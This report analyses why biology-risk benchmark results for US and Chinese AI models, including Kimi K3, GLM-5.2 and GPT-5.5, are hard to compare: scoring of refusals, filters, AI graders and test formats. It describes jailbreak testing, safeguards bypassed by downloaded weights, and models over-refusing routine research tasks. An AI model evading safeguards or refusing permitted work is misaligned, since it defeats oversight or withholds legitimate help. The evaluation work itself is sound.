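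On a test with 850 easy questions and 150 hard ones, two models might both answer all the easy questions, while one gets 30 of the hard ones and the other gets 60. They would score 88% and 91%. The second model solved twice as many hard questions but leads by only three points because most of the test is easy. Faulty answer keys compress the scores further. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 95%, and some of the difference between two strong models would depend on how often they happened to give the same wrong answers as the key.

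Some parts of LAB-Bench are closer to saturation than others. On ProtocolQA, which covers failed laboratory protocols, xAI reported 79% for both Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, equal to the human baseline. Between those models, the FigQA score rose from 34% to 66%, still below the human baseline of 77%, and the score on cloning questions rose from 46% to 67%, passing the human baseline of 60%. A single LAB-Bench average would combine the unchanged score with the two that rose sharply, and it would also depend on which parts a developer had included.

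ProtocolQA also comes in different formats. OpenAI disclosed that it had changed the test from multiple choice to open-ended for the o3 card, to make it harder and more realistic. In SpaceXAI's open-ended version, the model must name the single most important mistake in a protocol. Grok 4.6 scored 79.6% on this version, down from 87.0% for Grok 4.5, while its multiple-choice LAB-Bench score rose from 71.1% to 80.7%. The two tests therefore rank the models' laboratory skills in opposite order.

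These tests are also limited in what they cover. WMDP was built mainly to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. LAB-Bench made its ProtocolQA questions by inserting errors into published protocols, and Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg still see some use in such tests, because a model that fails them probably poses little added risk. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 both pass, so the tests don't help rule out added risk from either model.

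In August 2026, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reported that many benchmark tasks no longer provided information about what new models could do. A smaller group of hard tasks still did, and recent gains were concentrated there. A US-China comparison restricted to those tasks would be more informative than one based on total scores, if testers had each model's answers to the individual questions.

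### Keys, rubrics and AI graders

Even on a test with an answer key, scores depend on how a program reads the answers. Reflection AI told models to reply with the word ANSWER followed by a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the program counted their answers as missing until Reflection AI removed it. Meta had a similar problem with badly formatted answers from Llama 4 Maverick and its own model, and used another AI model to extract the choices. Without such corrections, a tester would have recorded lower scores for the same knowledge.

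Free-text answers require more judgment from the grader. Reflection AI graded answers to World Class Biology, SecureBio's written test, with a jury of three models: Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b. All three were also being tested, so each helped grade its own answers. Using a jury dilutes any favoritism, and because the jurors are open-weight models, other testers can reproduce the grading. But if a juror gives higher marks to answers that resemble its own, the two Chinese jurors could slightly raise the scores of Chinese models. Regrading a sample with a different jury would show whether this happened.

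A small difference in graders' strictness can look like a difference in models' ability. As an invented example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct. A lenient grader accepts 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so the model scores 52.5%. A stricter grader accepts 85% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones, so the same model scores 43.5%. If one grader marked a Chinese model and the other marked an equally accurate US model, the nine-point gap would come entirely from the grading.

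SecureBio's own results on this test show a similar gap, though perhaps for a different reason. In April 2026 it scored the pre-release GPT-5.5 at 53.2%. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored the new model at 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for the older model. The April build may have differed from the released model, or SecureBio may have used different software around it or treated refusals differently. Someone comparing GPT-5.5 with a Chinese model could accurately cite SecureBio for either figure.

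RAND has studied whether AI graders can replace experts in grading laboratory protocols. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tested 11 models on biology questions and on writing step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques. Someone could use these techniques to make harmless stand-ins for biological threats. An AI grader marked the instructions against the team's rubrics, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest.

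The team found that the grader applied the rubrics as well as human experts did, but called this result preliminary and wanted a more rigorous study. The team also had trouble writing clear rubrics and deciding how to treat the order of steps. Those problems would affect human graders too, so an expert and an AI model could agree perfectly while using a rubric that gives credit for the wrong things.

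The models in that study are also old. A grader that can mark instructions written by GPT-4 may do worse on answers from models that are better at biology than the grader, as happens when an open-weight jury marks the newest systems. Evaluators would have to check the grader's agreement with experts again for each new generation of models, and separately for Chinese and US models if their answers differ in style.

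Later work from RAND supports keeping the grader simple. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on open-ended tasks in different fields. A design with a single rubric reduced the average grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with RAND's baseline graders. The best version did as well as a small pilot group of human graders, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The human graders weren't experts, so the result doesn't show whether such a grader can distinguish a sound virology protocol from a merely plausible one.

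Human experts are still the standard for grading quality, but they are expensive and, as the VCT baseline showed, they disagree with one another. If two testers each hired one expert to mark written answers, part of the gap between their results could come from differences in how the two experts mark.

### What developers tell readers about their tests

Readers could adjust for many of these differences if developers described them. STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria in six groups:

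- the threat the test relates to, what result would cause concern, and an example question
- the number and type of questions, the scoring method, and how graders worked
- the model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the effort made to draw out its ability
- the scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions
- a human baseline or another point of comparison
- the conclusions, what evidence would overturn them, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release

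The grading criteria are the most useful for comparing scores across companies. A developer that uses an AI grader should name the underlying model, describe how it marks answers, and report whether anyone compared it with human graders or other AI graders. A developer that uses people should describe them and report how often they agreed. The developer should also say if the human baseline came from a different version of the test.

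Three of STREAM's authors then applied it to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged the test descriptions under the first five groups of criteria and each report as a whole under the sixth. For most tests, two of the three scored the report separately, and then all three settled the disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that 16 of 23 criteria were met at least partly in at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. Descriptions of individual tests met fewer. OpenAI's description of ProtocolQA met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least partly, but its description of a set of long-form biorisk questions met only 8 of 22. Anthropic's best description met 11 of 23, and Google's best met 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question, a full account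 of how testers had drawn out the models' abilities, or the conditions under which the developer would change its conclusion.

Google reported confidence intervals for its VCT results but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported a baseline but no labelled intervals. When the analysts added the human score to Google's chart, they warned that the experts had taken the harder all-correct version of the test and Gemini the single-choice one. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared far ahead of the experts, but part of that lead came from the easier format.

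All three reports are from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and the analysts chose them because they were among the most detailed available. None came from a Chinese developer. The analysts' findings therefore can't show whether US developers have improved since, or how a DeepSeek or Qwen report would do.

More recent reports still vary widely on the same criteria. For MBCT, Reflection AI gives the number of questions, the release date of the question set, the scoring rule, the number of runs and the source of its human baseline. For VCT, SpaceXAI gives Grok 4.6's score and reasoning effort and says that safeguards were off, but it omits the number of questions, the answer format and a human baseline. Those three details would fit in one sentence, reveal nothing hazardous, and let readers decide whether Grok 4.6's 67.4% can be compared with GPT-5.5's 52.0% or GLM-5.2's 56.4%.

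## How filters and refusals change knowledge scores

Even with the same questions and format, a model's score depends on what testers record when it doesn't answer. The invented model Alder scored 48% when blocked questions were marked wrong and 69% when they were left out. The gap can be wider for real US models behind strict biology filters.

### What each treatment assumes

Suppose a test has N questions. A model refuses R of them, or a filter blocks them, and the model gets C of the others right. The two usual scores are:

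Refusals marked wrong: C / N

Refusals left out: C / (N − R)

To measure a model's knowledge, a tester would need to calculate (C + q × R) / N, where C is the number of correct answers, R is the number of refusals, N is the total number of questions, and q is the share of refused questions that the model would have answered correctly. Nobody can observe q. Marking refusals wrong sets q to zero, which is lower than blind guessing would score on a multiple-choice test. The resulting error grows with the number of refusals.

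A score that leaves out refused questions is accurate only if the model would have done as well on them as on the questions it answered. It is too high if the filter mostly blocks hard questions and too low if it mostly blocks easy ones.

In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports two scores for a private set of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, the original score and one that counts every refusal and every cautious partial answer as correct. The second score sets q to one and gives a ceiling, (C + R) / N. A ceiling below the level of concern is useful for ruling out a dangerous ability, because the model would stay below that level even with full credit for those responses. The ceiling is a poor basis for ranking models, because a refusal counts as correct even when the model doesn't know the answer. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.5 fell short of the 80% expert baseline "when we exclude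 refusals", which could mean dropping them or counting them as correct.

Some testers let a second model answer the blocked questions. Anthropic's filter could pass a flagged prompt from Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones, and 55.56% when refusals were marked wrong. About 38 of the 93 points had therefore come from Opus 4.8, and without them Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch happened automatically and appeared only in a separate log, so a tester who didn't search the logs could have published Opus 4.8's biology answers as Fable 5's.

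Fable 5 refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions, but the company's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. A high overall score therefore doesn't show that a tester measured a model's knowledge of biology.

### The Anzen Research audit of Kimi K3

Agarwal tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service, with the filter and reasoning on, and on Together AI, with both off. Each run included every question once, without tools and at the provider's default settings. Agarwal also ran the same tests on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

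Agarwal does not say which configuration produced Kimi K3's 88.9% on the WMDP biology questions. It can't have been Moonshot's service with blank responses marked wrong, because that service's filter returned nothing for 93.1% of the 1,273 questions, which the audit classes as benign. Only about 88 questions got a response, so the highest possible score was 6.9%.

The 88.9% doesn't look like a score on those 88 questions alone, either. Agarwal's margin of error runs from 87.1% to 90.6%, which fits about 1,273 answers. With 88 answers, it would run from roughly 80% to 95%. The audit's list of runs also includes a Kimi K3 score of 89.1% from 6,365 answers, exactly five passes through the test. Both scores most likely come from Together AI.

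If so, the scores of 88.9% for Kimi K3 and 26.4% for Claude compare a Chinese model without a filter to a US model with one. If Agarwal had used each developer's own service and marked every blank wrong, Kimi K3 would have scored 6.9% at most. Claude's score would then have been nearly four times as high as Kimi K3's, and Claude would have appeared to have more knowledge of biology.

Kimi K3 might have scored above 88.9% with reasoning on, but Moonshot returned too few answers to tell. In the general refusal test, Kimi K3 declined 70% of harmless prompts on Moonshot's service, against 4% on Together AI. Agarwal attributes the difference to the filter, which is plausible because most of the harmless prompts got empty responses. But reasoning changed along with the filter, so the test can't separate their effects.

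### Working through Claude's score

In the audit, the filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions. Claude answered 65.1% of the remaining 516 correctly, or about 336, which gives its overall score of 26.4% of all 1,273 questions. The table shows its overall score under different assumptions about the blocked questions.

| Assumption about the 757 blocked questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
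| Claude would get none right | 336 of 1,273 | 26.4% |
| Claude would guess blindly among four options | about 525 of 1,273 | 41.3% |
| Leave them out | 336 of 516 | 65.1% |
| Claude would match GPT-4o's 85.0% | about 979 of 1,273 | 76.9% |
| Claude would get all of them right | 1,093 of 1,273 | 85.9% |

Even if every blocked question were counted as correct, Claude would score 85.9%, below Kimi K3's 88.9%. Taken at face value, these scores would settle the comparison in Kimi K3's favor.

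However, Claude's 65.1% is oddly low. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 85.0% on the full test, which is about 191 mistakes in 1,273 questions. Claude apparently made 180 mistakes in only 516. The questions that passed the filter may have been unusually hard. Claude may also have declined some of them in its own words, or given answers that the scoring program couldn't read, and the program may have marked those replies wrong.

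About 120 such replies would explain the gap. Claude would then have 336 correct answers out of 396 real attempts, or 85%, the same as GPT-4o. Its highest possible score would also rise, because those 120 questions would be added to the 757 for which Claude's answer is unknown. If all 877 were counted as correct, Claude would score 1,213 of 1,273, or 95.3%, well above Kimi K3. The conclusion that Kimi K3 knows more than Claude therefore depends on how many of Claude's 180 mistakes are such replies.

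Agarwal published the answers that Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave to each question, so anyone can check. A reader could first separate Claude's wrong choices from its replies that contain no choice, then score GPT-4o and DeepSeek on only the 516 questions that Claude's filter let through. If their scores also drop to around 65%, those questions are harder than the rest. If their scores stay near 85%, the problem is probably in Claude's replies or in how the program read them.

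The logs might also explain a smaller error. Agarwal gives a range of 62.4% to 67.7% for the 65.1% score, which would be right for 1,273 answers. With 516 answers, the range should be about 61% to 69%.

The audit has other limits. Agarwal worked alone, and Moonshot had not yet responded to the findings when the audit came out. Without Kimi K3's answers to individual questions, nobody can rescore it on the 516 questions that Claude received. GPT-4o's score is the only US result in the audit without a serious refusal problem, but GPT-4o dates from May 2024, more than two years before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. Kimi K3 scored four points higher than GPT-4o, but strong models score near the maximum on this test, so the lead is weak evidence about how Kimi K3 compares with US models from 2026.

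### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5

Turning off the filter removes much of this uncertainty. In its April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5 without OpenAI's biology filter, SecureBio ran its question sets on the later of the two pre-release versions. The model refused no questions on VCT or MBCT, and 0.1% of questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), which covers practical work with viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse. Its scores on these three tests would be almost the same however SecureBio treated refusals. The model refused 4.9% of questions on World Class Biology.

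SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with many models that had refused far more questions. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on HPCT, and only two models beat it on the refusal-corrected score: Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90% of the test, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35%. Opus 4 also beat GPT-5.5's 56.2% on MBCT, but refused more than half of the questions. SecureBio was careful to make these refusals clear. It described GPT-5.5's MBCT score as the highest among models that answered more than half the test, and its charts show results with many refusals in a fainter color.

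The gap between a model's lowest and highest possible scores equals the share of questions it refused. For Opus 4 on HPCT, that gap is more than 90 percentage points. Its score on the full test could be anywhere from below 10% to above 90%, so its refusal-corrected lead over GPT-5.5 is close to meaningless. GPT-5.4's possible scores span 35 points, which is still far too wide a range for ranking two closely matched models.

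On World Class Biology, which OpenAI model scores higher depends on how refusals are counted. With refusals left out, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the test. If refusals were marked wrong, its score would fall to about 48%, while GPT-5.5 would still score at least 50.6%. To match GPT-5.5's 53.2% on the whole test, GPT-5.4 would have to get about a third of its refused questions right. That seems likely, since it got 57% of the others right, unless the refused questions were much harder.

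### Why the remaining questions may be unrepresentative

A filter meant to prevent help with dangerous pathogens is likely to block the most specialised questions on HPCT and allow those that resemble ordinary laboratory work, which are probably easier.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* provides some evidence on what triggers refusals. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine research tasks based on published studies and 46 tasks that concealed a biological hazard in seemingly normal research. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

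LatchBio attributes this to wording. The routine tasks used terms such as "pathogen" freely, while specialists had written the hazardous ones to avoid obvious warning signs. Most refusals came from the provider's filter. For GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined 4%. These were long research tasks rather than exam questions, but a filter that reacts to vocabulary would also skew a knowledge test. The questions that got through would contain fewer alarming words and could be easier or harder than the full set.

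Agentic tests suggest that the error goes in both directions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models three laboratory design tasks that involved writing and running code. It left refused attempts out of the scores and flagged any result where a model refused at least half of its attempts. In one task, the model had to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and join. The last column below shows roughly how the models would have scored if refusals had counted as zero.

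| Model | Attempts refused | Score with refusals left out | Score with refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 91% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 76% | 76% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 75% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 70% | 35% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score well above the two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, when refusals are excluded, but below both when refusals count as zero. The Chinese models' scores barely change because they refused almost nothing, so nearly all the uncertainty in this US-China comparison comes from the US models' scores.

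Leaving refusals out of the score may also make a model look worse than it is. Of two older Claude models in the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 refused nothing on the task of designing DNA fragments and scored 96%. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released alongside it as the stronger model, refused 52% of its attempts and scored 71% on the rest. On a task about programming a laboratory robot, where neither model refused anything, Opus 4 scored 93% and Sonnet 4 scored 51%. Opus 4 may be worse at designing DNA fragments, but the attempts it didn't refuse may also have been unrepresentative of its ability.

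If a model refuses every attempt, leaving refusals out produces no score. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attempt at the third task, which concerned the security checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Qwen3.5 scored 57% and Kimi K2.5 scored 44%. Recording the US models' results as zero would have badly understated their ability, judging by a later OpenAI model. The safeguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol also refused this task, but SecureBio found that a version without trained refusals scored higher than any other model it had tested.

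Evaluators who have each model's individual answers can reduce the problem by scoring all the models on only the questions that none of them refused. For example, SecureBio could compare GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the 65% of HPCT that GPT-5.4 answered, though the result would apply only to the less sensitive part of the test. This wouldn't work for Opus 4, which answered too few questions for a comparison.

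### When a refusal contains an answer

Both usual treatments also depend on the tester being able to tell a refusal from an answer. This is easy when a service returns an error but harder when the model replies at length. Liu and colleagues used an AI model to read the transcripts and counted an attempt as refused if the tested model cited safety concerns and gave only a partial answer or none.

GPT-5.5 often refused a request but still answered part of it. On the task about DNA suppliers' checks, it fully or partly refused 23% of attempts, but SecureBio found that it usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. In SecureBio's protein-design tests, it would decline the request, propose a safer alternative and then include much of what the original task required.

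SecureBio's tests differ in how they score a model that refuses but still answers. On ABC-Bench, one of the two published scores counts a refused attempt as zero, even if the answer was partly right. On the protein-design tests, the raw score keeps the points the model earned after refusing, and the corrected score drops the whole run. The raw score is the better measure of what a user could get from GPT-5.5, because the user would still receive the useful material in a reply that began with a refusal.

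Even with the filter off, refusals hid some of GPT-5.5's knowledge. Two of the three SecureBio scientists who questioned it by hand had trouble finding the limits of its knowledge because it repeatedly refused questions in their areas of virology.

### Why GPT-5.5's refusal rate could not be compared with GPT-5.4's

SecureBio drew no conclusion from GPT-5.5's lower refusal rate on BioTIER because only GPT-5.4's rate included prompts blocked by a filter. For example, if an older model's filter stops 50% of prompts and the model declines 30% of the rest, its total refusal rate is 65%. A newer model with no filter that declines 45% of all prompts would look more permissive, even though its training may have made it stricter.

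OpenAI's system card and SecureBio's report differ on GPT-5.5's safeguards. According to the card, the versions SecureBio tested had stronger guardrails than OpenAI's previous leading model. SecureBio wrote that their behavior was consistent with earlier models such as GPT-5.4. The card alone therefore gives a more favorable impression of the safeguards than SecureBio's report supports.

SecureBio avoided the problem for GPT-5.6 Sol by measuring ability and refusals separately. It tested the model's abilities with the filter off and ran BioTIER only after the limited release. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones.

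### Who gets a model without its filter

OpenAI turned off the filter for SecureBio's GPT-5.5 test. A developer can go further and provide a "railfree" or "helpful-only" version, which has neither the filter nor a trained tendency to refuse. A fair US-China comparison has to use the same level of safeguards for both countries' models.

| Safeguards present | US example | Chinese open-weight example |
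|---|---|---|
| Filter and trained refusals | GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's public API | Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service |
| Trained refusals only | GPT-5.5 as SecureBio tested it | Kimi K3's weights on Together AI |
| Neither | Railfree GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3's weights after someone has trained the refusals away |

Comparing a US model without guardrails to a Chinese model with its ordinary weights would favor the US model on any test that the Chinese model sometimes refuses. CAISI kept the level of safeguards the same when it tested GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, CAISI received one version close to the public model and another with reduced refusals, and found no broad increase in security-relevant biological abilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

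The developer chooses who gets this access and can attach conditions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, also received a railfree GPT-5.6 Sol for tests of software skills. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its public post. SecureBio lets developers read its reports in advance and point out confidential business information, but does not let them remove unfavorable results. It also says publicly when it considers its access insufficient. Both arrangements depend on the developer's willingness to invite the tester again.

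Some customers can also get models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 for approved research organisations and selected government bodies. OpenAI trained it to answer advanced biology questions and doesn't block its replies in real time. The model still refuses malicious requests, and OpenAI monitors its use and can withdraw access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar arrangement, in which life sciences researchers apply through a verification program.

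These programs are designed for people doing biology. OpenAI asks applicants for its life sciences access to verify their identity and affiliation, and to show a biology research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. An auditor working alone would probably struggle to qualify for either. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would also be a poor substitute for GPT-5.5 in a comparison with Kimi K3, because OpenAI gave it extra training in biology. It scored 63.2% on OpenAI's test of practical laboratory work, while GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%.

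Ordinary customers who run biology tests risk losing their accounts, as Agarwal did. Agarwal sent WMDP questions through an OpenAI key on 6 August 2026 and used the same key to grade answers on another test on 8 August, the day OpenAI revoked it. The logs contained no answers that OpenAI's usage flag had blocked or cut short, so the revocation did not distort the scores already collected.

Revoking access could prevent someone from repeating or extending the work. Some of the traffic before the revocation came from using an OpenAI model as a grader. An auditor who uses a US model to grade a Chinese model's biology answers could therefore lose access to the US model.

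## GLM-5.2 tested as downloaded weights and through its public service

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 under the MIT license, which lets anyone run and change them, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). Auditors who have downloaded the weights can keep testing the model even if Z.ai withdraws it, but they can lose access to a US model overnight.

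CAISI ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers, while SaferAI sent its tasks through Z.ai's public API. CAISI found that the model refused some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than US models did. Press coverage of SaferAI's study reported that the model refused no biology tasks. The difference in questions probably explains more of this discrepancy than the difference in access.

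### CAISI's test of the downloaded weights

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. It did not test the model through Z.ai's API or any other hosting company. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and ran a compressed copy, because Z.ai seemed to serve the same version to its own customers.

For biology, CAISI wrote a private set of sensitive questions. It put them to each model with and without a public jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. AI graders decided whether each reply fully complied with the request. Because a model can respond to a jailbreak without giving anything useful, a second measure used a rubric for each question to count the relevant keywords in the reply. Neither measure checks whether a reply is correct.

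GLM-5.2 complied more often than the US models, with and without a jailbreak, and gave more detail. It answered less often than the other Chinese models in the test, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4. Jailbreaks often made its replies less detailed, and CAISI called it moderately robust to them.

CAISI's text gives the order of the models but not their rates, which appear only in a chart. It also doesn't say how many biology questions there were. Its equivalent test for hacking had 30 requests. If the biology set were the same size, a model that complied half the time would have a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points:

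1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.18

Chance could then easily explain a ten-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, but not a 60-point gap between GLM-5.2 and a Claude model.

CAISI tested biological ability only within two sets of science questions that also cover chemistry and physics, which it gave to the US models with their filters off. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On the harder FrontierScience, they scored 74.5%, 79.5% and 79.0% respectively. GPT-5.5's leads of four or five points are less than two standard errors, so these tests barely separate the three models.

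### Refusal rates from BioTIER

SecureBio's BioTIER gives actual refusal rates for most of the models CAISI tested, using a much larger set of prompts. When Marshall and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 on 24 June, it refused 33.4% of the 398 hazardous prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 refused about 95%, and GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% in May and 52.3% in July. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused less than 30%. The models rank in the same order as in CAISI's test.

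The study also reports enough to calculate how many prompts each model usually answered, meaning that it refused them in six or fewer of ten attempts. For example, GLM-5.2 usually answered all 12 prompts on one topic, which made up 4.23% of all the hazardous prompts it usually answered. The total must be 12 / 0.0423, or 284.

| Model | Weights | Hazardous prompts usually answered, of 398 |
|---|---|---|
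| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | Closed | 137 |
| gpt-oss 120B | Open, US | 234 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open, Chinese | 284 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Open, Chinese | 292 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open, Chinese | 322 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open, Chinese | 324 |

GLM-5.2 refused more prompts than any other Chinese model in the table, but only eight more than Qwen3.5. The US models differ far more from one another. In July, GPT-5.5's refusal rate was 19 percentage points above GLM-5.2's and 43 points below Claude Opus 4.8's, so an average for US models would describe neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.8 well.

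CAISI's US reference models were all closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B would have been a useful addition, because CAISI could have downloaded it and run it without a filter, as it did with GLM-5.2. In BioTIER, the refusal rates of gpt-oss 120B and GLM-5.2 were 14 points apart. The smaller gpt-oss 20B refused 37.1%, less than four points more than GLM-5.2. Among models that anyone can download, the gap in refusal rates between the two countries is therefore much smaller than the gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude.

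These rates can't simply replace the ones missing from CAISI's text, because the prompts are different and Marshall and colleagues accessed models through APIs, where a host may add its own filter.

### Filters on one side of the comparison

In its biology safeguard test, CAISI ran Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters that the public encounters, including any that their developers had built for biology. It ran GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 without filters to match how people would run these Chinese models on their own hardware.

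The setup makes sense if the question is what a malicious user can get. They can't switch off Anthropic's filter, but they can avoid Z.ai's by downloading GLM-5.2's weights or finding a hosting company that adds no filter.

CAISI's setup can't show whether US developers train their models to be more cautious. A US model could decline a question because of its training or because a filter blocked it, and CAISI's result combines the two. GLM-5.2 was tested without a filter, so only its training could make it decline.

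A filter can greatly raise a measured refusal rate. When Marshall and colleagues first tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, its refusal rate on BioTIER's hazardous prompts was 12 points above GLM-5.2's. After Google added a filter, the gap was 40 points, though Google probably hadn't changed how it trained the model.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a more direct test. SecureBio gave several versions of the same OpenAI model, with different safeguards, a task about getting past the security checks on DNA orders. Every version with the full public safeguards refused, but an early version with the biology filters off rarely did. A tester who saw only the public configuration would have recorded a refusal every time and could easily have credited the refusals to the model's training. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused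 every request on the task even without the filters.

Other US models may also depend heavily on filters, which caused most of the refusals in LatchBio's benchmark.

CAISI could have separated the two effects for at least some models. Its tests of ability used versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their filters off. If it had also given those versions the sensitive biology questions, it could have compared them with GLM-5.2 on trained refusals alone.

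### SaferAI's test through the public API

SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on two biology tests, LAB-Bench and BioMysteryBench. According to The Next Web, which relied on a TechCrunch report, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the two US models on hacking and biology.

The article gives no biology scores, and a lag in months is hard to interpret without them. Testers usually calculate a lag by finding an older US model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. This method works poorly on the parts of LAB-Bench that are close to saturation, where a new Chinese model could match several US models released many months apart.

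GLM-5.2 also accepts only text, as Willison points out, so it can't take LAB-Bench's questions about scientific figures in their normal form. A fair comparison would leave those questions out for Claude and GPT-5.5 too.

The same limit helps explain the 56.4% that Reflection AI reported for GLM-5.2 on the second edition of VCT. Only 107 of that edition's 279 questions are text-only, so GLM-5.2 could not have scored above 38% if Reflection AI had marked all the others wrong. The 56.4% is therefore almost certainly a score on the text-only questions, which is another reason not to compare it with GPT-5.5's 52.0% on the full original test.

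### Which models refused the biology tasks

The Next Web wrote that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, and contrasted this with Claude Opus 4.7, whose constant refusals kept SaferAI from completing the hacking test. The article doesn't say that Claude also refused the biology tasks, though a reader could easily assume so. It gives no refusal figures for GPT-5.5.

Another account of SaferAI's study says that none of the three models refused the biology tasks. This is consistent with The Next Web's report that GLM-5.2 refused none, but if so, the US models didn't differ from it in refusals, at least on biology.

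This account seems plausible given the results on BioTIER's harmless prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 answered only 78.7% of them, so it sometimes refuses ordinary biology. But Marshall and colleagues list the topics of the 28 harmless prompts it usually refused, and most were close to dangerous subjects, such as how pathogens evolve. It usually answered all six prompts on common molecular biology techniques and all six on genetics, the topics most like LAB-Bench's questions about protocols and DNA sequences. GPT-5.5 answered at least 98% of the harmless prompts.

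The headline version is probably true but leaves out an important part of the result. Marshall and colleagues describe LAB-Bench as a test of how useful models are to researchers, rather than of risk alone, so refusing to answer its questions would usually be a mistake. SaferAI's hacking results are much better evidence of a difference in safeguards, because Claude did refuse in those tests.

This weakens Henry Papadatos's case for treating GLM-5.2 as the greater biological danger if that case rests only on SaferAI's biology results. Those results show that the model is capable and that Z.ai's service didn't stop it from doing the tasks. The evidence that GLM-5.2 is also more permissive than the closed US models comes from CAISI's questions and BioTIER's hazardous prompts.

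### Why the two results can both be right

| | CAISI | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to GLM-5.2 | Weights on CAISI's own servers | Z.ai's public API |
| Biology questions | Private set of sensitive questions | LAB-Bench and BioMysteryBench |
| What was graded | Compliance, by AI graders, and detail, by keyword rubrics | Ability on research tasks, with refusals noted |
| Filters on GLM-5.2 | None | Any that Z.ai applied |
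| Filters on US models | The public ones | Not specified in The Next Web's report |
| Finding for biology | Answered more than the US models and less than other Chinese models | A few months behind the US models, with no refusals |

GLM-5.2 refused more often in CAISI's test than in SaferAI's, most likely because CAISI chose sensitive questions and SaferAI used research tasks. If access were the only difference, the model should have refused at least as often in SaferAI's test. Its trained refusals were present in both tests, and Z.ai could have added a filter to the API that SaferAI used, while CAISI ran the model on its own servers without one.

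CAISI saw the same pattern when it tested GLM-5.2 on hacking. The model refused most of the 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of the ten long technical tasks that involved building working attacks. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping when a request isn't openly malicious. If the model treats biology the same way, it could decline an alarming question and still complete a research task that draws on similar knowledge.

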